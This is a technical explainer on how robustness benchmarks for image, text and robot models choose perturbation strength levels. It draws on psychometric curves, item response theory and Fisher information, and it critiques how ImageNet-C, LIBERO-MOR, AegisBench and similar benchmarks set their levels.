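# Choosing perturbation strength in robustness benchmarks

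## What a perturbation benchmark measures, and what edit strength means

A perturbation benchmark tests how well a machine-learning model handles altered inputs. Its designer takes an ordinary test set, edits the inputs in a controlled way (noise on a photograph, typos in a question, a reworded instruction), runs the model on both versions and compares the outputs. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) follows an international standard in defining robustness as the degree to which an AI system maintains its level of performance whatever the circumstances. A perturbation benchmark measures one part of this, robustness to changes in the input.

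*BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tests models that read images and text together, using questions like a chemistry problem with a drawing of a molecule and four answer options. It blurs the images at four strengths, numbered 1 to 4. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and the number is the standard deviation of the bell-shaped curve that sets how far the mixing reaches. At 1, a person could probably still read the atom labels. If a designer raised the strength to 10, 20 and then 40, the labels would run together, then the bonds, until the picture was a grey smudge from which neither a chemist nor a model could get the answer. Unless the question's wording gave the answer away, every model would then be guessing and would score about 25 percent. If the blur were too faint to notice, every model would score the same as it did without blur. Neither extreme shows which model copes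 better with blur.

### Edits and their strength

A perturbation, or edit, is a deliberate change to a test input. Its strength is its size on a stated scale, which many papers call "severity" or "intensity". In *VLM-UQBench* (2026), a benchmark for the uncertainty of image-and-text models, an edit of family k at strength λ turns a clean pair of image and question into an edited pair. Each family of image edits has its own scale for λ. Representative values include 10 for blur, 0.2 for darkening and 50 for Gaussian noise, but comparing these numbers does not show which edit is stronger.

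Each additional strength level requires another run through the test set, so designers usually test only a few fixed levels. The best-known example is ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs with five levels, introduced by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) uses three levels (low, mid and high) and adds some on/off edits, such as turning the image upside down, that have no adjustable strength. A strength-response curve plots accuracy, or another output measure, against strength, and the designer sees it only at the tested levels.

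For images there is also a common scale of sorts. Subtract the original from the edited version pixel by pixel, square the differences, add them up and take the square root: the result, the ℓ2 norm, is the length of the change. *PerturbScore* (2023) contrasts this with text, where no such obvious measure exists and the choice of one is partly subjective. *AgentDiff* (2026), a study of AI agents, uses four side by side:

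- the number of character edits relative to the length of the text (normalised Levenshtein distance)
- the overlap in tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads
- the distance between embeddings, which are numerical representations of the two texts
- the change in length

All of these measure how far the edited text is from the original, not how the edit affects the question. Inserting "not" adds only a few characters but can reverse the answer, while rewording the whole question can leave the answer unchanged. Tran's *perturber* (2026), which describes a software library of text edits, measures the two separately, using edit distance for surface change and a separate language model to judge whether the meaning has survived. *VeRA* (2026), which generates variants of mathematics problems, scores the size of an edit by averaging the relative change in the numbers with the change in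 the wording. This score also measures only how much a variant differs from its original, not how much harder it is to solve.

Unlike the edits described so far, an adversarial edit depends on the model under test, because an attacker searches within a size limit for the change that hurts that model most. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the probability of a correct answer averaged over a set of edits chosen in advance, and adversarial robustness as the lowest such probability over all changes smaller than some budget b. In the adversarial case, b is the edit strength.

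### Accuracy drop and flip rate

The accuracy drop is accuracy on the unedited inputs minus accuracy on the edited ones, in percentage points. A model that answers 88 percent of questions correctly with unedited images and 76 percent at a given blur level has a drop of 12 points at that level.

How far accuracy can fall depends on the questions. Guessing among four options earns 25 percent on average, and the wording of a question may give away the answer without the image. Saxena and colleagues therefore also run each model without images, and define visual gain as the accuracy that the images add. If the same model gets 40 percent without images, its visual gain is 48 points, and the 12-point drop is a quarter of that. When the drop equals the visual gain, the edit has done as much damage as deleting the image. The drop can be even larger, because a bad image sometimes misleads a model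 more than a missing one.

The flip rate is the share of items whose answer changes between the two versions. It can be large even when the accuracy drop is tiny. If an edit to 100 questions turns 10 right answers wrong, 9 wrong answers right, and 5 wrong answers into different wrong ones, accuracy drops by 1 point but the flip rate is 24 percent. Tran warns that somebody who reads only the mean accuracy would conclude that the edit does nothing. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead call the share of changed predictions "flip probability" and use "flip rate" for its ratio to the same figure for AlexNet, an older image classifier. AlexNet is their reference model, a model whose measured behaviour is used to gauge how hard an edit is.

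Many models choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same question can give different answers even without a meaningful edit. A finite test set adds uncertainty, because a different draw of questions would have given a slightly different score. The noise floor is the change that these two causes produce by themselves. In the 100-question example, the choice of questions alone gives the 1-point drop a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the drop is too small to distinguish from noise. If the model always repeats its answer to an unchanged question, the edit caused all 24 flips. Otherwise, a single run cannot separate the flips the edit caused from those that would have happened anyway. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) ran each condition once, so it treats the instability it measures as an upper bound on what the edits caused.

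### Answers that should stay and answers that should change

Whether a flip is an error depends on how the edit should have affected the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrows a distinction from software testing. In an invariance test, the output should stay the same. For example, replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet to an airline should not change whether a model classes the tweet as friendly. In a directional expectation test, the output should change in a known way. If a model correctly marks two questions about the population of England as duplicates, it should mark them as different once Turkey replaces England in one of them. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the corresponding failures, in which a model changes its answer although nothing of substance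 has changed, or keeps its answer although the true one is now different.

Same-output tests use meaning-preserving edits, which leave the original correct answer correct. Romanou and colleagues also require that the edit not remove information needed to answer. In the blurred molecule example, the right option never changes, but a strong enough blur removes the evidence for it. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) add in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* that preservation is a property of the edit, not of the model. A model's success or failure on an edited question therefore doesn't prove whether the edit was harmless.

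In a same-output test, every model passes if the edit is too weak, so the result is uninformative and may be misread as a sign of robustness. If the edit is too strong, it removes the evidence the model needs, and the designer wrongly counts the model as fragile.

In a changed-output test a weak edit does a different kind of harm. The designer expects a new answer, the edit was not large enough to call for one, and a model that sensibly keeps its old answer goes down as unresponsive. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, are concerned with this case. They edit either the question or a model's written reasoning to see whether the final answer follows. In one of their examples the edit turns bacon from a meat into a vegetable, a drastic change of meaning on its own, but the question does not depend on it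 and the answer should stand. So they define strength by the effect on the argument, on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Strength | What the edit does to the support for an answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Preserves the meaning, or changes it without disturbing the reasoning |
| 1 | Might disturb the reasoning, but does not remove or reverse the support for an answer |
| 2 | Notably weakens, removes or reverses that support, without clearly favouring another listed option |
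| 3 | Clearly shifts support to another listed option |

On this scale, a model should keep its answer at 0 and change it at 3. The middle is harder to judge, and human raters disagreed more often there than at the ends.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts its edits to medical questions into "preserving" and "destructive" ones. Destructive edits change clinical evidence that sound reasoning should register, such as "acute" to "chronic" in a question about mountain sickness. A destructive edit is meant to matter, but it does not necessarily change the correct option. When the old answer remains defensible, a model that keeps it may have overlooked the edit or may have weighed it and been right, and the flip rate is the same in both cases. The paper therefore also checks whether the written reasoning mentions the new wording.

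### The senses of output diversity

Strong edits can also make a model give the same few answers whatever the input, a failure known as answer collapse. Detecting it requires a measure of output diversity, a term that has several meanings.

One is variety across items. A model answers each question in the test set once, and the designer counts how often it chose A, B, C and D. The usual summary is normalised answer entropy:

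H = −Σ p log p / log K

Here p is the share of answers that went to an option, the sum runs over the K options, and an option the model never chose contributes zero. Dividing by log K, the largest value the sum can take, puts H between 0 and 1. With four options, H is 1 if the model chooses each equally often, about 0.42 if the shares are 85, 5, 5 and 5 percent, and 0 if it always picks the same option. Rehman and Shafique compute entropy this way from the answers over the whole test set, so they don't need the model's internal probabilities. They then report how much the entropy falls as a proportion of its value on clean images.

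A high H doesn't mean a model's answers are good, since a model that guesses evenly scores 1. A perfect model scores below 1 if the correct options in the test set are unevenly split. With a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, its H is about 0.92.

A second sense is variety over repeated samples, where one model answers the same question many times with random sampling on. The same formula applies, with p now the share of samples that gave each answer. Hiremath and Hiremath define the entropy of a model's answers to a single input along these lines. If a model always gives the same answer to any one question, but its answers are spread evenly over the options across questions, its entropy is 1 across items and 0 over repeated samples. For a model that guesses evenly, both are 1. Subtracting the average entropy per question from the entropy of the pooled answers gives the mutual information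 between question and answer, which measures how much the answers depend on the question. On the same normalised scale, it is 1 for the first model and 0 for the guesser. It is also 0 for a model that always answers C, so answers that depend little on the question can be very varied or all the same.

Diversity can also mean differences between models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a study of open-ended writing, distinguishes "intra-model repetition", where one model keeps producing similar responses to a prompt, from "inter-model homogeneity", where different models produce similar responses. In multiple-choice tests, good models agree on easy questions because they are right, so agreement on the same wrong option is more informative. Free text needs a baseline as well. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues,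 2026) objects to judging the similarity of responses to one prompt against responses to unrelated prompts, because texts on a shared subject will look alike anyway.

The variety among the edited inputs also matters, especially when a generative model does the editing. *SDEdit* (2021) adds noise to a picture and has an image generator rebuild it. More noise makes the result more realistic but less faithful to the original, and *Differential Diffusion* (2023) notes that people now call this trade-off "strength". At high strength, more of each picture comes from the generator, so a hundred different originals may come back looking rather alike. Romanou and colleagues raise the same worry about text, that a language model paraphrasing test questions may standardise their wording and so make them easier. If a model's answers then become less varied, the questions may be the cause. One possible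 check is to compare the spread of a writing-complexity score across documents before and after rewriting, as *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) does.

### The design problem

The designer has to choose a few strength levels for each type of edit, and the scales are not comparable across types. In a same-output test, the upper limit is the strength at which the answer can no longer be recovered, while in a changed-output test, the lower limit is the strength at which the old answer stops being right. Edits must also be strong enough for their effects to exceed the noise floor but weak enough that the models' answers still depend on the question, so a middle range tends to be most informative. That range varies by model. A blur that barely affects the strongest model may reduce the weakest to guessing, yet comparing them requires using the same images for both.

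## Why theory predicts a useful middle range of strength

If half of a class scores 100 percent on an exam, the exam cannot rank the students in that half. Test designers call this a ceiling effect, where scores bunch at the highest possible value and no longer show real differences. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale. For example, most preschool children would score near the minimum on an intelligence test written for adults, however much their abilities differed.

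In a perturbation benchmark, a model's ceiling is usually its accuracy on unedited inputs, and its floor is what it can score without the evidence the edit removes. A weak edit leaves every model near its ceiling, and a strong one pushes every model to its floor. Psychologists have long studied the region in between, in research on perception and on examinations, and both fields use nearly the same S-shaped curve.

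### The psychometric function

In psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, experimenters present a stimulus at several intensities and record how often the observer responds correctly at each. The psychometric function is the curve that relates performance to intensity. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, give its general form as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

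Here x is the intensity and F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate γ is the performance with no signal. If the observer must pick one of n alternatives, experimenters usually fix γ at 1/n. The lapse rate λ is the error rate that remains however clear the stimulus is, for example because the observer blinked. The threshold is the intensity at which performance reaches a stated level, and the slope is how fast performance changes there.

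Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams (2019), in *Learning to Observe*, applied this to edited photographs. They showed 120 people pairs of images, one of which had an object made brighter or darker, and asked them to click on the original. They set the threshold at 75 percent correct, halfway between guessing (50 percent) and perfect performance. Their software chose each new edit strength based on the person's earlier answers, to keep the trials close to the threshold.

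Researchers have since fitted such curves to AI models. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) asked image-and-text models whether they could see a pattern at various contrasts and defined the threshold as the contrast at which a model answers yes half the time. Its formula has no guess rate, so it assumes that a model never reports a pattern in a blank image. Each condition had 10 presentations, which gives a standard error of about 16 percentage points near the threshold if the answers are independent. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted S-shaped logistic curves to results from three perceptual tasks. On a scale where 0 means that the stimulus explains nothing, the fit was 0.67 for judging contrast, 0.37 for classifying shapes and 0.15 for comparing sizes.

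Even rare lapses can distort a fitted curve. In an example from Wichmann and Hill, an observer completes six blocks of 50 trials and makes one careless error at the highest intensity. If the analyst assumes a lapse rate of zero, that error cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560, because the curve has to approach 100 percent, where errors are almost impossible, and can only accommodate this one by flattening. If the lapse rate is free to vary between 0 and 0.06, the slope is 1.062. Wichmann and Hill add that an observer who really lapses more than 6 percent of the time needs encouragement or replacement. A model that gets 88 percent on unedited inputs is already at twice that limit, so a curve fitted to its results should start from 88 percent.

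### The item characteristic curve

Psychophysicists usually vary the stimulus and keep the observer the same. Item response theory, the branch of test theory behind many standardised exams, takes a single question and plots the probability of a right answer against the ability of the test taker. This plot is the item characteristic curve. De Ayala (2022), in *The Three-Parameter Model*, writes it in a form equivalent to

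P = χ + (1 − χ) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − δ)))

where θ is the test taker's ability, δ the question's difficulty, α its discrimination (how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test takers) and χ the probability that somebody of extremely low ability gets it right. Ability and difficulty enter only through their difference, so they share a scale.

To carry this over to a perturbation benchmark, let edit strength play the part of difficulty and let a model's robustness play the part of ability:

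p(s) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(k(s − t)))

Accuracy at strength s depends on the guess rate g, the slope k and the model's tolerance t, which is the strength at which the model has lost half of its accuracy above guessing. With four options, accuracy at t is 62.5 percent. The formula is a psychometric function that decreases as strength increases, with a lapse rate of zero.

The guess rate is hard to estimate from a curve if nobody has scored near the floor. De Ayala plots two curves, one with χ = 0.435 and one with χ = 0, that differ by less than 0.01 for all abilities between −1 and 1. Only data from much weaker test takers would show which is right. Similarly, we can't tell how low accuracy would fall from a benchmark that uses only mild edits. It isn't always safe to assume the floor is 1/n, either. De Ayala notes that people usually do worse than random guessing would predict, because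 some wrong options are attractive. A model that falls back on option A will score the percentage of questions whose correct answer is A. Running the models without images, as Saxena and colleagues do, measures the floor directly.

### A worked example with two models

Take four answer options (g = 0.25), a slope of k = 2, and two models that differ only in tolerance: 2.5 for model A and 3.5 for model B. The formula gives these accuracies, with gaps calculated before rounding:

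| Strength | Model A | Model B | Gap (points) | Items needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 99.8% | 1.2 | 880 |
| 2 | 79.8% | 96.4% | 16.6 | 56 |
| 3 | 45.2% | 79.8% | 34.7 | 27 |
| 4 | 28.6% | 45.2% | 16.6 | 130 |
| 6 | 25.1% | 25.5% | 0.4 | 158,000 |

The last column is roughly how many items each model must answer for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 percent significance level, if the two models get independent samples of items. It comes from the formula

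n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / (pA − pB)²

The model with the higher tolerance is better at every strength, but a 500-item benchmark would probably detect the difference only at the strengths in the middle three rows.

In the table, the gap at 0.5 is less than three times the gap at 6, yet detecting it takes about 180 times fewer items. This is partly because the formula squares the gap, but mostly because scores vary less by chance at 0.5. Near 100 percent, almost every answer is right and scores hardly fluctuate, while near 25 percent, guessing makes them fluctuate a lot.

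That advantage of weak edits depends on both models getting every unedited item right. If they get only 88 percent right, and the curve falls from 88 to 25 instead of from 100 to 25, the number of items needed at strength 0.5 rises from 880 to about 18,000, because ordinary errors obscure the few that the edit causes. At strength 3, the number rises only from 27 to about 42.

All these figures are normal approximations, and the 880 is unreliable because model B would make fewer than two errors on average in a sample of that size. Giving both models the same items, called pairing, reduces the number of items needed. In the best case, model A fails every item that model B fails, and the requirement drops to about 670 items at strength 0.5 and 15 at strength 3. Pairing helps much less at strength 6, where both models are mostly guessing and their guesses are independent.

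### The most informative strength for one model

A benchmark may also need to measure a single model's tolerance. Fisher information states how much one answer contributes to such an estimate. If each item contributes I, the standard error after n items is about 1/√(nI). For an answer that is either right or wrong,

I = (dp/dt)² / (p(1 − p))

An item is worth more if accuracy at that strength depends steeply on tolerance, and less if accuracy there varies a lot by chance. For the curve above, dp/dt = k(p − g)(1 − p)/(1 − g), and substituting this gives the information of the three-parameter model:

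I = k² ((p − g)/(1 − g))² (1 − p)/p

If the edit is very strong, p approaches g and the squared term goes to zero. If it is very weak, p approaches 1 and (1 − p) goes to zero. The information therefore goes to zero at both extremes and peaks somewhere between them.

Without guessing, the formula reduces to k²p(1 − p), which is largest when accuracy is 50 percent, exactly at the model's tolerance. Guessing moves the peak to a slightly weaker edit. De Ayala gives the distance, which in the present notation is

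(1/k) ln((1 + √(1 + 8g))/2)

For g = 0.25 and k = 2 it is 0.16, so the best strength for model A is about 2.34, where its accuracy is 68 percent. On a harder item, more of the right answers are lucky guesses, which provide no information about the model. Guessing also lowers the peak from 1 to 0.62, so the designer needs about 60 percent more items for the same precision.

The shift is too small to matter much in practice, and with a ceiling of 88 percent it shrinks to about 0.05. Using a strength far from the peak matters far more. With 500 items, the standard error of the estimated tolerance is about 0.06 at the best strength, 0.19 with edits two units weaker than the model's tolerance, and 0.74 with edits two units stronger. An error of 0.74 is too large to tell model A from model B.

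The slope determines how wide the useful range is. At k = 2, the middle half of the fall in accuracy spans about 1.1 units of strength. At k = 8 it spans less than 0.3, so on a benchmark with levels at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a model could lose almost no accuracy at one level and be close to guessing at the next.

### Models with very different tolerances

Suppose a benchmark compares two fragile models, with tolerances of 1 and 1.5, and two robust models, with tolerances of 5 and 5.5, again with k = 2 and four options. At strength 3 they score 26.3, 28.6, 98.7 and 99.5 percent. This strength easily separates the fragile pair from the robust pair, but the gap is only 2.2 points within the fragile pair and 0.8 within the robust pair. No single strength separates the models well within both pairs. The gap between the fragile models would be 18 points at strength 1.25, where both robust models are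 at the ceiling, but the robust models would need a strength of 5.25 to show the same gap, and by then both fragile models are at the floor.

Spreading the items over several strengths covers more models but measures each model less precisely than a test built for it. The psychometrician Frederic Lord described this trade-off for exams in *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test* (1952). He found that, when all questions discriminate equally well, a test of mixed difficulty separates test-takers near any one ability level less well than a test whose questions all suit that level.

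Fisher information quantifies the trade-off between spreading items over several strengths and concentrating them at one. For a model with a tolerance of 3, spreading 500 items evenly over strengths 1 to 5 yields about a third as much information as putting all 500 at the most informative strength for that model. For a model with a tolerance of 1, the same spread yields about 40 times as much information as putting all 500 at strength 3. A designer who doesn't know the models' tolerances in advance can spread the items, accepting less precision for models in the middle of the range to avoid learning almost nothing about those at the ends. Adaptive testing, which chooses each model's next items based on its earlier answers, reduces this loss of precision.

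### Output diversity and mutual information

A model that always answers C varies its answers least across items, and one that guesses at random varies them most, but the mutual information between question and answer is zero for both.

The same is true of the mutual information between the correct option Y and the model's answer A:

I(Y; A) = H(A) − H(A | Y)

where H(A) is the entropy of the answers over the whole test and H(A | Y) is the entropy that remains among items with the same correct option. On a four-option test in which each option is correct equally often, both terms are 0 bits for the constant answer and 2 bits for the random guess, so the difference is zero in both cases. For a model that is always right, it is 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

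High output diversity therefore does not prove that a test still works. In the two-model example, if wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the output entropy is 2 bits at every strength. Yet the mutual information for model A falls from 1.88 bits at strength 0.5 to 0.14 at strength 3 and almost zero at strength 6. A designer who monitored only the entropy would miss this drop.

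Low diversity is better evidence of trouble, because the mutual information between the answers and the correct options cannot exceed the entropy of the answers. Answers split 85, 5, 5 and 5 percent have an entropy of 0.85 bits, so they carry at most 0.85 bits of information about the correct options, whatever the model's accuracy.

Mutual information also has limits as a guide to strength. At strength 0.5 it is close to the maximum for both models (1.88 and 1.98 bits), although the test barely separates them, so it can help detect edits that are too strong but not edits that are too weak. It does not measure accuracy, so a model that always chose the option after the correct one would reach 2 bits while getting every answer wrong. Small samples inflate it, and even random guessing gives about 0.06 bits on average over 100 items.

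### Assumptions that can fail

The calculations so far assume that one number, a model's tolerance, describes everything an edit does to that model. But a model may cope well with blur and badly with typos, in which case it has a different tolerance for each type of edit and there is no overall ranking of models. Even for a single type of edit, the ranking can change with strength if the models' slopes differ. If two models both have a tolerance of 3, but the first has a slope of 4 and the second a slope of 1, the first is ahead by 19 points at strength 2 and behind by 19 points at strength 4.

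An item's difficulty also depends on more than its strength. In the size task of *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, stimulus strength alone ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 61 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Adding the model's confidence in its answer raised this to 68 percent, so items of the same strength still differed in difficulty for the model.

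Item response theory also assumes that, once ability is taken into account, success on one item does not predict success on another. De Ayala warns that items built on the same passage or figure often violate this assumption, and that analysts who ignore the violation overestimate how much information a test provides. Versions of the same question edited at five strengths are related in the same way as five items on one passage. A benchmark with 500 edited items may therefore rest on only 100 questions, in which case the standard errors above would be too small.

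The theory also assumes that the curve falls smoothly as strength rises. Perception research has exceptions to the equivalent rule that stronger signals are easier to perceive. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* includes a version of the psychometric function in which performance rises with intensity and then declines at high values. Similarly, a light blur could mislead an AI model by making one letter look like another, while a heavy blur could make it ignore the image and answer correctly from the text. Accuracy would then dip and recover, so there might be two useful ranges of strength, or a range that testing only a handful of levels would miss.

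Finally, the edit must not change the correct answer. Suppose that a strong rewording changes the right option on 30 percent of the items and the designer keeps the old answer key. A model that answers every edited question correctly scores 70 percent. A model that ignores the edits, perhaps because it memorised the original questions in training, scores 100 percent and looks more robust. If the share of altered answers grows steadily with strength, the first model's accuracy falls along a smooth curve like the ones above, so someone has to check the edited items to find the error.

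## How published benchmarks have set their strength levels

The most informative strength depends on how much editing the models can tolerate, and designers usually fix their levels before they know that. Designers may explain their reasons in their papers, but those reasons don't show whether the levels work. Levels picked by feel may separate models where carefully argued ones fail to. Designers may also have tuned their levels by trial and error without reporting it.

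### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to photographs from ImageNet. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each type has five strength levels, so there are 75 corrupted versions of the test set.

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" uses several strength levels because real corruptions vary in intensity. An appendix shows a frog under five levels of impulse noise (scattered wrong-coloured pixels) and describes the corruptions as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". Neither the main text nor the appendices give a rule for placing the levels within that range.

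The code takes each strength level from a fixed list of numbers. For Gaussian noise on images 64 pixels wide, the copy in YAMLE, a machine-learning library, lists standard deviations of 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.18, as fractions of the full brightness range. The steps are nearly even, but the list contains no explanation for stopping at 0.18 rather than 0.3.

### Dividing by AlexNet's errors

The same level number can be much harder for one type of corruption than for another. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. To make scores more comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each model's errors by those of AlexNet, their reference model. The corruption error of model f on corruption type c is

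CE(f, c) = Σ E(f, s, c) / Σ E(AlexNet, s, c)

where E is the share of images the model gets wrong at level s, and both sums run over the five levels. As a percentage, AlexNet scores 100 on every type. The mean over all 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE.

Here are four of the scores for ResNet-50, a newer classifier. Multiplying the first two columns gives its actual error rate.

| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's corruption error | ResNet-50's average error |
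|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | 71% |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 71 | 61% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77 | 47% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | 32% |

ResNet-50 makes more mistakes under the contrast edit than under JPEG compression, but its corruption error is lower for contrast because that score is divided by AlexNet's error rate, which is much higher for contrast.

Dividing every model's errors on a corruption type by the same number rescales the scores but doesn't change the images or the models' ranking within that type. A level that reduces every model to its minimum accuracy still contributes one of the five terms in the sum.

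Dividing by AlexNet's error gives some corruption types more weight than others. An extra percentage point of error adds 1.8 points to the corruption error for brightness but only 1.1 for impulse noise, where AlexNet's average error was 92.3 percent. If model X has 5 points less error than model Y on brightness, 7 points more on impulse noise, and the same error elsewhere, Y has the lower average error but X has the lower mCE. The choice of baseline can therefore decide which of two models scores better. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong, which would turn the score into a plain average, but this is true only for putting the types on a common scale.

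They also define a relative score, which uses the same strength levels but divides each model's increase in error over clean images by AlexNet's increase. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises by 47 points and AlexNet's by 45, so ResNet-50's relative score is 104, compared with an ordinary score of 80.

### Levels copied into later benchmarks

Other researchers have reused these levels for different tasks. Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, applied 14 corruptions at five levels to 3,000 images and asked models roughly 16,000 questions about them. To reproduce realistic conditions, they took their parameters from ImageNet-C and from Imgaug, a library for altering images. But Hendrycks and Dietterich report no measurements linking the ImageNet-C levels to real photographs, so reusing those levels doesn't show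 that the corrupted images are realistic. The new task may also need finer detail, since a blur that leaves a bus recognisable can make its route number unreadable.

Ishmam and colleagues object that mCE depends on a reference model, and propose five measures that don't. Some of these depend instead on where the levels are set. One is the rise in error from clean images to level 1, relative to the clean error, so a designer could change the score by moving level 1. Another is the slope of a line fitted to error against level number, which treats the levels as evenly spaced. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measures ImageNet-C-style levels with three standard indices of image distortion and finds that the steps are uneven. For some corruptions, the measured distortion increases only weakly or irregularly with the level.

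*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of an image, reuses the ImageNet-C corruptions but drops level 5 because it often hides the object. Its detailed tests use Gaussian noise and shot noise (the graininess of low light) because both consistently lowered a model's performance at level 4. ImageNet-C-bar and 3D Common Corruptions went further and calibrated new corruptions against the ImageNet-C levels.

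### Setting the limit by eye

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) strengthened each of 32 types of perturbation until they themselves could no longer understand the road scene. They took the last strength before that point as the maximum and divided the range into five uniform steps.

The procedure sets the top level so that a person can still make out the scene. The researchers judged this by eye, however, and a scene can be understandable overall even when a distant pedestrian is no longer visible. The only reason for the other four levels is that they are evenly spaced, which can still miss the useful range if the strength-response curve is steep.

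### Bundles and counts of text edits

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tests AI agents on 20 tasks, such as booking a meeting or finding the cheapest flight. The strength of the edits to the instructions is ε, the sum of the weights of all the edit types applied. The paper sets ε to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 but doesn't state the weights.

The contents of the levels also change within the paper. In the definition, 0.1 means replacing words with synonyms, while in the experiments it also includes changing date formats and reordering constraints. Paraphrases and mid-task corrections belong to 0.3 in the definition but to 0.2 in the experiments, and Gupta leaves 0.3 for future work. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9 percent at 0 to 88.1 percent at 0.2, or from 155 to 141 of 160 runs. The edits together probably did some harm, but the result doesn't show which ones were responsible.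 Without the weights, 0.2 is only a label for a larger set of edits than 0.1, and there is no basis for calling it twice as strong.

A count of edits has a clearer meaning, since ten typos are twice as many as five. Romanou and colleagues varied the number of typos and padding characters in each prompt for two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typos increased. Padding with spaces or blank lines had little effect, but padding with quotation marks caused sharp drops at higher counts. The same number of edits can therefore be a mild perturbation with one type of edit and a strong one with another.

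The main *Brittlebench* results use one default setting for each edit instead of these curves, such as a typo probability of 0.5 per word and per character, five padding characters at each end of the prompt, or a probability of 0.3 that a word is split or merged. Romanou and colleagues list these values without explaining them, but they did check that the edits preserve meaning. An AI judge examined 2,400 questions with the four riskiest kinds of word-level edit and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer. This is good evidence that the edits are not too strong to preserve meaning, but it doesn't help choose among the many settings that would pass the same test.

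### Strength-response curves for robots

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven robot models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements, on 40 simulated tasks such as putting a mug in a microwave. It used 22 types of edit at three strength levels and published every parameter, but gave no reason for the values.

The spacing between strength levels differs by perturbation type. Delays to the robot's movements go up evenly, from one time step to three to five, while the share of the camera view that is covered doubles from 10 to 20 to 40 percent. For missing readings of the robot's own position, the kind of edit also changes between levels. Level 1 drops 10 percent of the readings and repeats the previous value, and level 2 drops half of them and substitutes zero.

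Chen and colleagues then plot each model's success at each level as a percentage of its success without edits. Under motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5 percent at level 1, 28.6 at level 2 and 2.2 at level 3, while TBD-VLA stayed near 68 percent at all three levels. When the researchers added a single distracting clause to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT kept 0.5 percent and AVA-VLA 1.6, while the other five models kept roughly 60 to 73 percent. One clause is the lowest level on a scale that counts whole clauses, so a designer would need a milder kind of distraction to compare OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA.

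Curves like these expose badly placed levels, but only after someone has paid for the runs. The study took 93,800 of them.

### Checking levels against an image statistic

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) comes closest to a rule for setting levels. It tests software that looks for missing people in drone photographs, using nine corruptions at three levels. Each corruption has an image statistic that must move in a stated direction as the level rises. For low light, mean brightness must fall. A program checks this by averaging the statistic over the same 20 randomly chosen images at each level. The low-light averages are 0.236, 0.153 and 0.118.

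Eight of the nine corruptions pass. Rain does not, because its streaks add edges to the picture while the accompanying blur removes edges. For rain, the generation settings, such as the number of streaks, were increased from level to level and the images were inspected by eye.

The check prevents level 3 from being milder than level 2 on the chosen statistic, at least on average, but it doesn't ensure that the levels are sensibly spaced. For glare off water, the share of saturated pixels rises by 0.007 from level 1 to level 2 and by 0.171 from level 2 to level 3, a step about 26 times as large. The check also doesn't ensure that a level is informative. The low-light levels pass it, but at level 3 none of the three detectors found any people in either dataset.

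Corruptions with similar values of the statistic can also differ in how much they impair detection. At level 3, smoke and dust leave almost the same contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489), yet on one dataset the detector YOLOv11 found 39 percent of the people through smoke and 6 percent through dust. Vinaykumar and Kamasani acknowledge this limitation and state that they chose the levels to span mild to severe and did not fit them to measurements from real incidents.

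### The reasons compared

| Reason for the levels | Where it appears | What the designers did |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Lambertenghi and colleagues; *SwordBench* | Set the maximum by eye, or dropped a level that hid the object |
| Inheritance | Ishmam and colleagues; *SwordBench* | Took levels from ImageNet-C, in one case also from a software library |
| Even spacing | Lambertenghi and colleagues | Divided the range below the maximum into five uniform steps |
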